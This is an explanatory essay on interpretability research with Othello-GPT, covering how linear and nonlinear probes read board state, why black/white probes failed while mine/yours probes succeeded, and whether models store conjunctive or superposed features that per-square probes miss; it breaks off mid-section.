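# Do language models encode world state in combinations that single linear probes miss?

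## How researchers read a board position out of a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next item in a sequence, usually the next word of a text. The text often describes a changing situation, such as which box holds a key or where the pieces stand in a chess game, and a record of that situation would help the model predict what comes next. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, look for such records in the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict one property of the situation from those numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, places the heyday of probing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers mostly probed for linguistic properties such as syntactic category or sentence length.

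Board games make a cleaner test than prose because every list of moves leads to exactly one position, which a short program can work out, so researchers always know what the probe should output. They commonly train one probe for each square, which suits a model that records the board one square at a time. But a model might also record several squares together, such as that three neighbouring discs all belong to one player, and probes for single squares might not reveal this. Much of the argument goes back to one small model of the game Othello.

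### The game

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, and Black moves first. A player must place each new disc so that an unbroken line of opposing discs lies between it and another disc of the player's own colour, along a row, column or diagonal. The player then flips the opposing discs in every such line to their own colour. Discs never leave their squares, and a player with no legal move passes. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, only lines that run through the new disc count, so flips do not cause further flips.

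A square can change colour without appearing in the list of moves, as D4 does in the federation's sample game. D4 starts out white. Black plays C4, which traps D4 between C4 and E4 and turns it black. White then plays C3, which traps D4 on the diagonal between C3 and E5 and turns it white again. If White had played E3 instead, which was also legal, D4 would have stayed black.

The moves therefore determine the position, though working it out is awkward. The list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but the colour of each piece depends on the order of the moves and on what stood on other squares, sometimes at the far end of the board, when each move was made.

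### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a model, Othello-GPT, only on such lists. It has the same architecture as the GPT models that write text but is much smaller. It has 8 layers and, according to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), 25.3 million parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The model receives these words as arbitrary symbols, and nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to C5 or that there is a board.

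The training data consisted of 20 million games of random legal moves, and the model's only task was to predict the next move. Because the moves are random, the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability. Li and colleagues describe the rule for legality as an OR on top of an AND. A move is legal if at least one of the eight lines leading away from the square contains opposing discs *and*, directly behind them, one of the player's own discs. Knowing the contents of just one other square is therefore never enough to tell whether a move is legal.

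On games outside its training data, Othello-GPT's top-ranked move was illegal in only 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. Memorization cannot explain this. Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible openings, about a quarter of all possible games, and trained the network again, and the error rate was still only 0.02%. A stricter measure is the total probability the model assigns to illegal moves, which Cao and colleagues found rose slowly over the game to 7.1% near the end.

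A related model trained on about 112,000 championship games made more illegal predictions (5.17%). Cao and colleagues also cite Vafa and colleagues, who found that the championship model accepted a next move after one opening but rejected the same move after another, although both openings led to the same board. The results below are for the model trained on random games.

### What there is to read

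Othello-GPT is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It turns each move into a list of 512 numbers and then revises the list layer by layer. The list that the model holds at one layer and one position in the sequence is an *activation*, and it is useful to picture it as a point in a space of 512 dimensions. Each layer adds its output to what is already there. The running sum at one position is the *residual stream*, which *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes as a shared communication channel among the model's components. With $x^l$ for the activation that enters layer $l$, the update has two steps:

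$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{Attention}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the sequence, which here are earlier moves. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on the current position alone and consists of *neurons*. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the activation, applies a function that passes large positive values and suppresses negative ones, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. A neuron's output can therefore stay near zero until several conditions hold together, which lets a transformer compute an AND.

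Nanda points out in a 2023 blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, that a transformer cannot track an Othello board the way a programmer would, with a loop that updates the board after every move. It has a fixed number of layers, far fewer than there are moves in a game, and must use them to compute the board at every position in the sequence in parallel. It is therefore rather surprising that the model represents the board at all.

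### The probes of 2022

For each square and each layer, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to say whether the square was black, white or empty. Their *linear probes* have the form

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(Wx)$$

where $W$ holds three rows of 512 weights, one row for each answer, and softmax turns the three resulting scores into probabilities. Each row is a *direction* in the space of activations, and the score measures how far the activation extends along it. A linear probe can weigh and add, and that is all. The *nonlinear probes* put a small layer of neurons in between, $p(x) = \text{softmax}(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2 x))$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.

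The linear probes did badly. Their error rate never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% for linear probes on an untrained network with random weights. The nonlinear probes' error rate fell to 1.7% at the seventh layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, and that the representation is nonlinear "in an essential way".

A nonlinear probe might compute the board itself rather than read it from the model, a standard worry that the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also raises. In the extreme case, the "probe" could be a second large network that reads off the moves and replays the game from the start. The results on the random network partly address this worry. Nonlinear probes did hardly better on it than linear ones (about 25% errors), so a small layer of neurons could not produce the board from just any scrambled copy of the moves.

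A probe can also pick up a by-product that the rest of the network ignores. To rule this out, Li and colleagues changed the activations on purpose and watched the output, which is what interpretability researchers mean by an *intervention*. They chose a square, say one with a white disc, and shifted the activation in small steps until the nonlinear probe reported black:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

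Here $B'$ is the altered board, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's prediction is from it, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The researchers repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth to the last, because later layers would otherwise draw on information the edit had not changed. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves among the predictions and the legal moves missing from them.

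Across 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors per position when the researchers edited the activations, against 2.68 when they left them unchanged. For another 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. This last comparison is the most persuasive, because the model could not have memorized the right moves for an impossible board from its training games.

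### Mine and yours

Many researchers expected networks to store features as directions, because networks mostly multiply by matrices, and a matrix can pick out any combination of directions. Othello-GPT looked like a counterexample because linear probes had failed on it. Nanda examined the network and noticed neurons that fired on every other move. Players alternate moves, and the same network predicts moves for both, so perhaps it encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move rather than the disc's colour.

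Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested this by keeping the linear probe and changing the labels from black, white and empty to mine, yours and empty. Accuracy passed 99% in the later layers and peaked at 99.6%. With the black and white labels it had stayed at 75%, because each colour switches between mine and yours every turn. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own model of the same size and found the same thing. The error rates, as percentages of squares, are as follows.

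| Probe and labels | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty, random network (Li and colleagues) | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Linear, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty (Hazineh and colleagues) | 9.2 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

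Interventions also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned one of the opponent's discs into one of the player's own by adding a constant multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream. This left 0.10 errors per position, about the same as the gradient method's 0.12. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors per position, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method.

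To judge probe accuracies like 75% and 99%, we need to know how well a classifier does without access to the network. Garg (2026) measured this in *How High Is 0.6?*. The classifier received a summary of the moves for each square (whether anyone had played there, which player, and how long ago) and did not compute flips. It was right on 80% of squares when the labels were black and white, which beat the 74% that Garg's linear probe reached. When the labels were mine and yours, the linear probe reached 99% and the classifier 81%. Flips are the part of the game that takes real computation, so this is good evidence that Othello-GPT computes them and represents the result linearly.

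### Does this amount to a world model?

People often summarize these experiments by saying that Othello-GPT has a "world model", but they mean different things by the term. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a modest definition that experiments can check. It requires a simple function, such as a linear one, that maps the network's activations to a simplified state of the world. An equally simple function of the raw input must not be able to recover that state, because then the network would have learned nothing. The state also must not follow trivially from the output, because then the task itself would force the network to represent it. Finally, the state must have a causal effect, so that editing the network's representation of it changes the output as predicted.

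Othello-GPT meets this definition, which does not require an ability to plan or simulate moves ahead. The linear probes provide the function, and the comparison with unflipped discs shows that the input alone does not suffice. A list of legal moves leaves much of the board undetermined, and the interventions show that the representation affects the model's predictions. *Map Users and Mapmakers (2026)*, a philosophical study of such attributions, also concludes that the interventions support a board representation with a demonstrated role in prediction, but argues that the term "world model" does not by itself establish understanding in general.

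The board does not explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the right set of legal moves often appears at an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests some shortcut for crowded positions. Edits to the board still worked in that phase (0.112 errors against 1.988), so the shortcut seems to exist alongside the board. Hazineh and colleagues trained a single-layer model that predicts legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes read the board from it with roughly 90% accuracy, but editing that board did not steer the model's predictions.

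### What sixty-four classifiers take for granted

The probe of Nanda and colleagues is a block of 512 × 64 × 3 weights that works as 64 separate three-way classifiers, one for each square, with no shared weights. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) call this "a bag of linear probes" in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, and point out that it leaves out structure the squares share.

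The researchers also chose what to probe for. They divided the board into squares, as people do, and gave each square three possible labels. Nanda and colleagues warn of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" when making such choices. They also trained linear probes to detect whether a disc had flipped on the current move, which drawings of an Othello board don't usually show. These probes reached F1 scores (a measure of accuracy for rare events) of up to 97%. The information was already in the activations, but researchers found it only because someone thought to probe for it.

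With this design, a probe that has the wrong labels or the wrong form can miss information that the activations contain, and its accuracy is then poor. This happened in 2022 with linear probes that used black and white as labels. The error was useful because their poor score stood out next to the nonlinear probes' excellent one, which led someone to look for the reason within a year.

A linear probe can also mislead researchers when its score is excellent, and they then have no reason to check further. Suppose a model tracks two squares, A and B, each of them mine, yours or empty, and keeps one number for each of the nine combinations, equal to 1 when that combination is on the board and 0 otherwise. A linear probe for "A is mine" could add up the three numbers for the combinations in which A is mine, and it would never make a mistake. A researcher would report a direction for square A, even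 though the model has entries only for pairs of squares and none for A alone. The probe would score just as perfectly on a model with an *additive encoding*, which adds one vector for A and one for B, each depending only on its own square.

No model could treat the whole board like the nine numbers, because 64 squares with three states each have $3^{64}$ combinations. The short lines of discs that decide whether a move is legal have far fewer, such as 27 for three squares. Othello-GPT has room to represent some of these combinations. Nanda estimates that two directions per square, one for mine against yours and one for empty, would take up 128 of the 512 dimensions, and a probe for single squares doesn't show what the other 384 contain.

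## What a probe for one square can and cannot detect

A probe for a single square can mislead in two ways. It can succeed on a model that stores nothing about that square alone, as in the example with nine numbers. It can also fail on a model whose activations fully determine what is on the square. The result depends on the encoding, so the encodings need exact definitions.

### Encodings of a board

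Let $s_i$ be the content of square $i$, so that $s = (s_1, \dots, s_{64})$ is a whole board, and let $x(s)$ be the model's activation for that board, averaged over the games that lead to it. An encoding is *additive* if

$$x(s) = c + \sum_i v_i(s_i)$$

where $c$ is a constant vector and $v_i(s_i)$ depends on the content of square $i$ and on nothing else. When D4 changes from yours to mine, an additive encoding shifts by the same vector whatever stands on the rest of the board. The vectors for different squares can have any angle between them.

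A *conjunctive feature* is an AND, equal to 1 when two or more particular squares all have particular contents and 0 otherwise. An example is "C3 is empty, D4 is yours and E5 is mine", which is one way for C3 to be a legal move. A *group feature* is an OR, equal to 1 when at least one square in a set has a particular content, such as a 5 somewhere in the top row of a Sudoku. A model can hold such features alongside an additive encoding by adding one more vector to the activation whenever the feature is 1. In neuroscience, Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) use the similar but broader term "conjunctive coding" in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* for any nonlinear mixing of several features, as opposed to separate or purely additive coding.

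Two more encodings differ in size. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, consider a world of $N$ parts, where part $n$ has $d_n$ possible states. A *joint* encoding has a separate dimension for every combination of states. A *factored* encoding keeps each part in a subspace of its own, perpendicular to the others. The dimensions they need are

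$$\text{joint: } \Big(\prod_n d_n\Big) - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{factored: } \sum_n (d_n - 1)$$

Five parts with three states each take 3^5 − 1 = 242 dimensions to encode jointly and 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 when factored. The ones are subtracted because the model tracks probabilities, which add up to one, so the last probability follows from the rest. When the state is certain, a factored encoding is an additive one in which the vectors for different parts are perpendicular.

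### What "distributed" can mean

People often call such representations "distributed", which can mean at least three things here. A feature can be spread over many neurons, it can depend on many squares of the board, or information about it can be present at many token positions.

A linear probe can still read a feature that is spread over many neurons, because it can weigh all 512 numbers at once. The individual numbers in the residual stream have no special status. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could transform such activations by an invertible matrix, undo the transformation in the weights that read them, and have a model that behaves identically. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two features each start on their own neuron. After a 45-degree rotation, both neurons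 respond to both features, but the features' directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost.

A probe reads the activation at only one token position, so it can miss information spread over several. In Othello-GPT, this problem largely disappears early on. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer "broadcast" each move to later positions. The accuracy of a probe for whether a square is empty rose from 76.8% before that step to 98.9% after it.

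Dependence on several squares is a separate matter, since it can occur within a single neuron at a single position and no rotation removes it. Anthropic also distinguishes composition from superposition, which the same word covers, because they differ in how they generalize and in which functions a linear readout can compute from them.

### Two squares and three codes

Take two occupied squares, A and B. Let $a = 1$ if the disc on A is mine and $a = 0$ if it is yours, and define $b$ the same way for B. Suppose all four combinations of $a$ and $b$ are equally common.

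Suppose first that the model uses an additive code, $x = c + a\,u + b\,v$, where $u$ and $v$ point in different directions. A probe for $a$ needs weights $w$ with $w \cdot u = 1$ and $w \cdot v = 0$. Such weights exist even if $u$ and $v$ are not perpendicular. For example, if $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (1, 1)$, the weights $(1, -1)$ work. The direction a probe finds may therefore differ from the vector the model adds. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call these the probe vector and the representation vector of a feature, and prove that the two can be almost perpendicular.

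What about combinations? The best linear fit to "$a$ and $b$" is

$$\frac{a + b}{2} - \frac{1}{4}$$

which gives $-\tfrac14$ when neither disc is mine, $\tfrac14$ when one is, and $\tfrac34$ when both are. The correct values are 0, 0 and 1. The fit is off by a quarter on every board, which leaves a third of the variance unexplained. Yet a threshold at one half classifies all four boards correctly. A researcher who trained a linear probe for "A and B are both mine" would get a perfect score from a model that has no such feature.

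The best linear fit to "$a$ xor $b$" (exactly one of the two discs is mine) is the constant one half, which explains none of the variance. Even with a threshold, a linear probe gets at most three of the four boards right. Neuroscientists face the same limit when they decode brain activity. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* notes that a linear decoder cannot read the xor of two cues from cells that each respond to one cue, but can read it from cells that respond to nonlinear combinations of the cues.

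Now suppose the model uses a joint code, with one dimension for each of the four boards. As with the nine numbers, a probe for $a$ adds the dimensions for the boards with $a = 1$ and is always right.

Finally, suppose that the activation stores $y_1 = a \text{ xor } b$ along one direction and $y_2 = b$ along another. Together they determine $a$, but $a$ is the exclusive or of $y_1$ and $y_2$, so no linear probe finds it. A nonlinear probe with two neurons would be enough, because $\text{ReLU}(y_1 - y_2) + \text{ReLU}(y_2 - y_1)$ equals $a$ on all four boards.

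The table gives the share of variance that the best linear fit explains and, in brackets, the share of boards that the best threshold classifies correctly.

| Property | Additive code | Joint code | Code with "a xor b" and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 0 (75%) |
| b | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) |
| a and b | 2/3 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 2/3 (100%) |
| a xor b | 0 (75%) | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) |

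Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences produced by five hidden processes, and a linear regression recovered the state of each process from the activations. They write that this result "leaves open whether the model represents these factors jointly or separately". They also prove that, when the factors are independent given the observed sequence, a linear map converts the joint form to the separate one without loss. The map computes the probability that one factor is in a given state by summing the probabilities of all combinations that contain that state.

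### The span criterion

Each number in an activation is some function of the board, and a linear probe computes a weighted sum of these functions plus a constant. The probe can therefore reproduce a property exactly if and only if the property's indicator (1 when the property holds, 0 when it does not) is such a sum. This rule covers every entry in the table. In linear algebra terms, the indicator must lie in the span of the constant and the functions that the activation encodes. Otherwise, the best linear fit is the indicator's projection onto that span.

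Linear probes can reveal the span of a model's features, but many different sets of features have the same span. Let $a$ and $b$ be the 0/1 values of two squares, and let $A = 2a - 1$ and $B = 2b - 1$, which take the values $\pm 1$. The product $AB$ then encodes their exclusive or. A model that stores $A$, $B$ and $AB$ along three perpendicular directions of equal length places the four possible boards at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A model with one dimension per board does the same, up to rotation, scale and a shift. Linear probes therefore cannot distinguish four joint features from two single-square features plus an exclusive or, and at this level there may be no fact about which set the model has. As Elhage and colleagues put it, whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features". Shi and colleagues distinguish between recovering a feature's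 value with a decoder, identifying the feature's direction, and showing that the model uses it.

The span also depends on which boards occur. Suppose the code is again "$a$ xor $b$" and $b$, but the training data leaves out the board on which both discs are mine. On the other three boards, $y_1 - y_2$ equals $a$ exactly, so a linear probe trained on them makes no errors there. On the missing board it outputs $-1$ instead of 1. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes failures of this kind, in which a probe makes no errors on the combinations in its training data but fails on new ones.

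In Sudoku, a model could encode which rows, columns and 3-by-3 boxes contain a digit without encoding which cells contain it. A digit appears at most once in a row, so "there is a 5 in the top row" equals the sum of nine single-cell indicators, and a linear probe can read this OR exactly from an additive encoding of the cells. But the cells can't always be recovered from the group features. If a partly filled grid has 5s in row 1, column 1 and row 2, column 4, moving them to row 1, column 4 and row 2, column 1 leaves a 5 in the same rows, columns and boxes. A model that kept only these group features would have identical activations for both arrangements, so no probe, linear or nonlinear, could recover which cells contain the 5s.

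### Single-square effects and interactions

The product $AB$ above is a case of a general result. As *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) recalls, every function of $n$ variables with values $\pm 1$ is a sum of products of those variables, in exactly one way:

$$f = \sum_{U \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\}} \hat f_U \prod_{i \in U} x_i$$

If the variables are independent and both values are equally common, the variance of $f$ is the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the constant. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) calls the part that comes from products of $k$ variables the weight of $f$ at level $k$. This is where the two thirds comes from, since

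$$a \text{ and } b = \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 A + \tfrac14 B + \tfrac14 AB$$

has three equal coefficients besides the constant, two of which belong to single squares. The exclusive or is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 AB$, with no single-square part at all.

The same idea works for squares with three contents and for a whole activation instead of a single number:

$$x(s) = \mu + \sum_i \alpha_i(s_i) + \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij}(s_i, s_j) + \dots$$

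Here $\mu$ is the average activation, $\alpha_i$ is the effect of square $i$ on its own, $\beta_{ij}$ is what the pair adds beyond the two separate effects, and further terms cover three or more squares. The split is unique if each term averages to zero over the contents of any one of its squares. An encoding is additive exactly when every $\beta_{ij}$ and every further term is zero. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) finds a similar split, $f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + f_{12}(z_1, z_2)$, in the outputs of kernel models, a simple class of learning systems. The pair term is zero for combinations absent from training, which leaves only the single effects.

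A per-square probe succeeds if, along some direction, the effect of its own square remains and all other terms cancel. In the joint code, $\alpha_i$ is present and a probe can isolate it, regardless of the interactions in other directions. In the code with "$a$ xor $b$" and $b$, the single-square effect of A is zero because A appears only as part of a product, so there is nothing to isolate. A good per-square score is therefore evidence about $\alpha_i$ but not about $\beta_{ij}$.

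Nanda's estimate of two directions per square gives Othello-GPT 128 possible single-square effects. Each of the 2,016 pairs of squares has $2 \times 2 = 4$ independent interactions, which gives 8,064 possible pair effects. Triples add another 333,312. The four centre squares are never empty, which lowers the single-square count to 124 and the pair count to 7,566.

An additive encoding of the board fits easily in the activation's 512 dimensions, but an encoding of all the pair effects does not. Even if every dimension not needed for single-square effects encoded pairs, linear probes could read at most 388 independent pair effects exactly, about one in twenty. Othello-GPT therefore cannot give every pair interaction its own dimension, though it could encode some of them.

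Single-square effects also explain a smaller share of a conjunctive feature as the pattern grows, and the share falls quickly. For a pattern that fixes the contents of three squares, with three equally likely contents each, they explain only 3/13, or 23%. In real games the contents of neighbouring squares are correlated, so the share will differ, and will probably be higher for many patterns.

### Why the black and white probes failed

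The linear probes that Li and colleagues trained on black and white labels met a real instance of an exclusive or. For an occupied square, let $M = +1$ if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $T = +1$ if Black is about to move and $-1$ if White is. A disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is yours and White is to move. With $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white, its colour is therefore

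$$C = M \cdot T$$

The colour of the disc is a pure interaction between $M$ and $T$. An activation that has one direction for $M$ and another for $T$ determines the colour, but if $M$ and $T$ are roughly independent, a linear probe for colour can do little better than chance.

The scores fit this account well. About 34 of the 64 squares are occupied on average over a full game. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed each disc's colour at random would be right on about 73% of squares. The black and white probes stayed at 75% in Nanda and colleagues' tests and reached a little under 80% in Li and colleagues' tests, so a linear probe seems to have some correlation left to use, but not much.

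Nanda tested the idea directly by training linear probes only on odd moves or only on even moves. $T$ never changes within either set, so the colour is just $M$ or $-M$, and the probes were almost perfect. They also worked reasonably well on the other half of the moves once Nanda flipped their output. Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probes of 2022 had learned to extract "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour" and take their exclusive or, and calls the case "a pathological example for linear probes".

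The exclusive or here combines the color of one square with the player to move, rather than combining several squares. It came from the researchers' choice to label squares black or white, while the model's own variable was simple. Anyone who treats black and white as the basic variables would have to describe the same model as encoding an exclusive or.

The black and white probes would have worked if the model had kept a joint code of each disc's owner and the player to move, because $M \cdot T$ would then have been in the span. A poor linear score can therefore be evidence against one kind of combined encoding, even when the information is present.

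### Separable and accurately readable features

The accuracies that researchers report for board probes are shares of correct classifications. As the example of "$a$ and $b$" showed, a probe can classify perfectly while its raw output is a poor copy of the feature. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, give the two properties separate definitions. A feature $f$ is *linearly separable* if there is a direction $r$ along which every activation with $f = 1$ lies further out than every activation with $f = 0$. It is *$\varepsilon$-linearly represented* if the readout comes within $\varepsilon$ of the correct value on every input:

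$$|\,r \cdot x - f\,| < \varepsilon$$

On the additive code, "$a$ and $b$" is separable, but every linear readout of its value has an error of at least one quarter on some board. Any linear readout $L$ of an additive code satisfies $L(1,1) + L(0,0) = L(1,0) + L(0,1)$. The correct values add up to 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so the sizes of the four errors must add up to at least 1.

This matters when the model has to use the feature in a further computation. Suppose that a move is legal if $a$ and $b$ are both 1 or if $c$ and $d$ are both 1, a miniature version of the rule in Othello. Each AND is linearly separable on an additive code of the four variables. But for any linear readout, the scores of the legal boards $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ have the same sum as the scores of the illegal boards $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,1)$, so no threshold can separate legal from illegal. If the activation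 contained an accurate feature for each AND, the model could add the two.

One neuron can compute whether two binary features $a$ and $b$ are both 1, because $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ equals 1 if they are and 0 otherwise. If the readouts of $a$ and $b$ are each off by less than $\varepsilon$, the neuron's output is off by less than $2\varepsilon$.

This can fail when the inputs are only separable. Hänni and colleagues consider points $(x_1, x_2)$ in a square around the origin, with the features "$x_1$ is positive" and "$x_2$ is positive". Three neurons are enough to make the AND of these features separable, because they can compute the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$, which is positive exactly when both are. Hänni and colleagues argue that no MLP layer of any width can do this, which is wrong, but their argument does show that no layer allows an accurate readout of the AND. Some of the points lie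 arbitrarily close to the boundary, and a layer's output changes at a bounded rate, so it cannot jump from 0 to 1 there.

### How superposition can defeat a probe

In the examples with two squares, every stored feature had room for its own direction. Elhage and colleagues use the term *superposition* for the storage of more features than there are dimensions, with directions that are only almost perpendicular. A readout of one feature then picks up traces of the others. Let feature $j$ have the value $z_j$ and the representation vector $\phi_j$, and let $r_i$ be the probe vector for feature $i$. The readout, as Garg and colleagues break it down, is

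$$\hat z_i = z_i\,(r_i \cdot \phi_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(r_i \cdot \phi_j)$$

The sum on the right is *interference*. It stays small as long as few features are active at the same time.

Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest possible case, in which two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. The best linear fit explains exactly half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are. The nonlinear readouts $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ are wrong only when both features are active and cancel. They explain $1 - p/(1-p)$ of the variance, which is 95% for $p = 0.05$. A low linear probe score therefore does not show that a feature is absent. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls superposition linear when a linear decoder can still recover the feature, and non-linear when only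 a nonlinear decoder can.

This example only partly defeats the usual probes, because they are classifiers and a threshold at $h = \tfrac12$ detects $f_1$ correctly unless both features are active. But suppose we add a third feature that contributes 2 to $h$ and allow only one feature to be active at a time. Then $f_1$ is active exactly when $h = 1$, and $h$ can be either lower or higher when $f_1$ is inactive, so no single threshold can detect it. More generally, Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe how squeezing many features into fewer dimensions can turn a boundary that is flat in terms of the features into a curved one in terms of the activations.

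Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions it takes to avoid this. Suppose there are $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(m/k)$ is enough. Linear probes that work for every combination of $k$ features need at least on the order of

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

The bound also holds when features are either on or off and probes only have to classify them. Adding a bias and an activation function to the probe hardly helps. For a million features with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that a model needs about 920 dimensions to store the features and about 20,000 for linear probes to read them all. A typical language model with 4,096 dimensions would have enough for the features but too few for the probes. The calculation sets the unknown constants in the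 formulas to 1, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Superposition is not much of a problem for single squares in Othello-GPT, since 124 effects fit easily into 512 dimensions and the mine and yours probes are 99% accurate. It is more likely to affect conjunctive features, because there are far more of them than dimensions and each is active on only a small share of boards. Superposition causes the least interference when features are rarely active. If a linear fit explained half the variance of a three-square pattern, the result would be ambiguous. The model might store the pattern with interference from many others, or it might store only the single squares, with correlations between them raising the fit above the 23% expected if they were uncorrelated.

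## Reasons to expect combined encodings, and reasons against

Othello-GPT has room for conjunctive features, but training might never produce them. The argument that it would has three premises: legal moves depend on patterns, familiar patterns are more efficient to store as single units, and training does not require the model to represent individual squares. All three are at least partly true, but they do not show that the model would encode patterns instead of individual squares.

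### Legal moves depend on patterns

A model that predicts Othello moves must compute ANDs over lines of discs, but only 960 such lines allow a capture. If $n$ squares lie in one direction from an empty square, $n - 1$ patterns allow a capture, one for each place where the player's own disc can end the row of opposing discs. Summing over all directions and all 60 squares where a player can move gives the total. A model that detected all 960 patterns would need only one OR per square to find every legal move.

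This premise about what the model computes is solid, but it doesn't show what the model stores. A neuron can detect a pattern across several separate squares and directly raise the score of the matching move, as some neurons in Othello-GPT seem to do. The pattern then exists only in the neuron, and the residual stream can still represent the board square by square.

### Familiar patterns are cheaper to store whole

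When features are in superposition, the number of dimensions a model needs depends on how many features are active at once. If four chess pieces usually occur together, the model can represent the group with one feature instead of four, so fewer features are active at once. Human chess players also seem to remember positions as groups of pieces.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed a chess master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. In middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon put the pieces on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master evidently relied on recognizing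 familiar groups of pieces, which Chase and Simon call chunks, rather than on a better general memory.

They timed the pauses between the pieces each player put down and counted a pause of more than two seconds as the start of a new chunk. Pieces within a chunk tended to defend each other, stand next to each other, or share a colour or type. In middle-game positions, the master's first chunk had 3.8 pieces on average, compared with 2.4 for the beginner's. Of the master's 77 chunks with at least two pieces, 47 contained a chain of pawns, and over three quarters belonged to three familiar types.

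A network trained on chess games might well learn similar features, and some features in chess models look like chunks. But Chase and Simon explain human chunks by the limits of short-term memory, which holds only about seven items, and an activation has no such limit. Othello-GPT can represent all 124 single-square effects at once without superposition. Limited space would matter more in chess, where a square has 13 possible contents and an additive encoding of the board takes more than 700 dimensions. Othello-GPT's training games also consist of random moves, so they lack the standard formations that human players repeat. In this respect they are closer to the random boards on which the master had no advantage.

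The human evidence also has gaps. Chase and Simon tested only three players, and the master recalled larger chunks than the beginner and also more of them (7.7 against 5.3 per middle-game position), which a fixed number of memory slots does not explain.

Encoding positions as chunks also requires a large dictionary. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, support an estimate of about 50,000 chunks for a master. They found that players recall mirror-image positions less well, and concluded that a chunk stands for particular pieces on particular squares, so a king castled on one side of the board needs a different chunk from a king castled on the other. A computer simulation that stored such chunks recalled 65% of the pieces in normal positions and 53% after a left-right reflection.

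Gobet and Simon also describe experiments by Saariluoma, who assembled boards from the quarters of four different games. Players recalled these boards about as well as real positions. Chunks therefore combine freely, and a memory made of them is additive over groups of pieces rather than single squares.

If a network encoded chunks, per-square probes might not reveal them, because a probe for a pawn on g2 could add up all the chunk features that include that pawn.

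### Training never asks for a board

Othello-GPT's training rewards only good predictions of the next move. When two different boards have the same legal moves, the best prediction is the same for both, so distinguishing them doesn't improve the model's prediction of that move.

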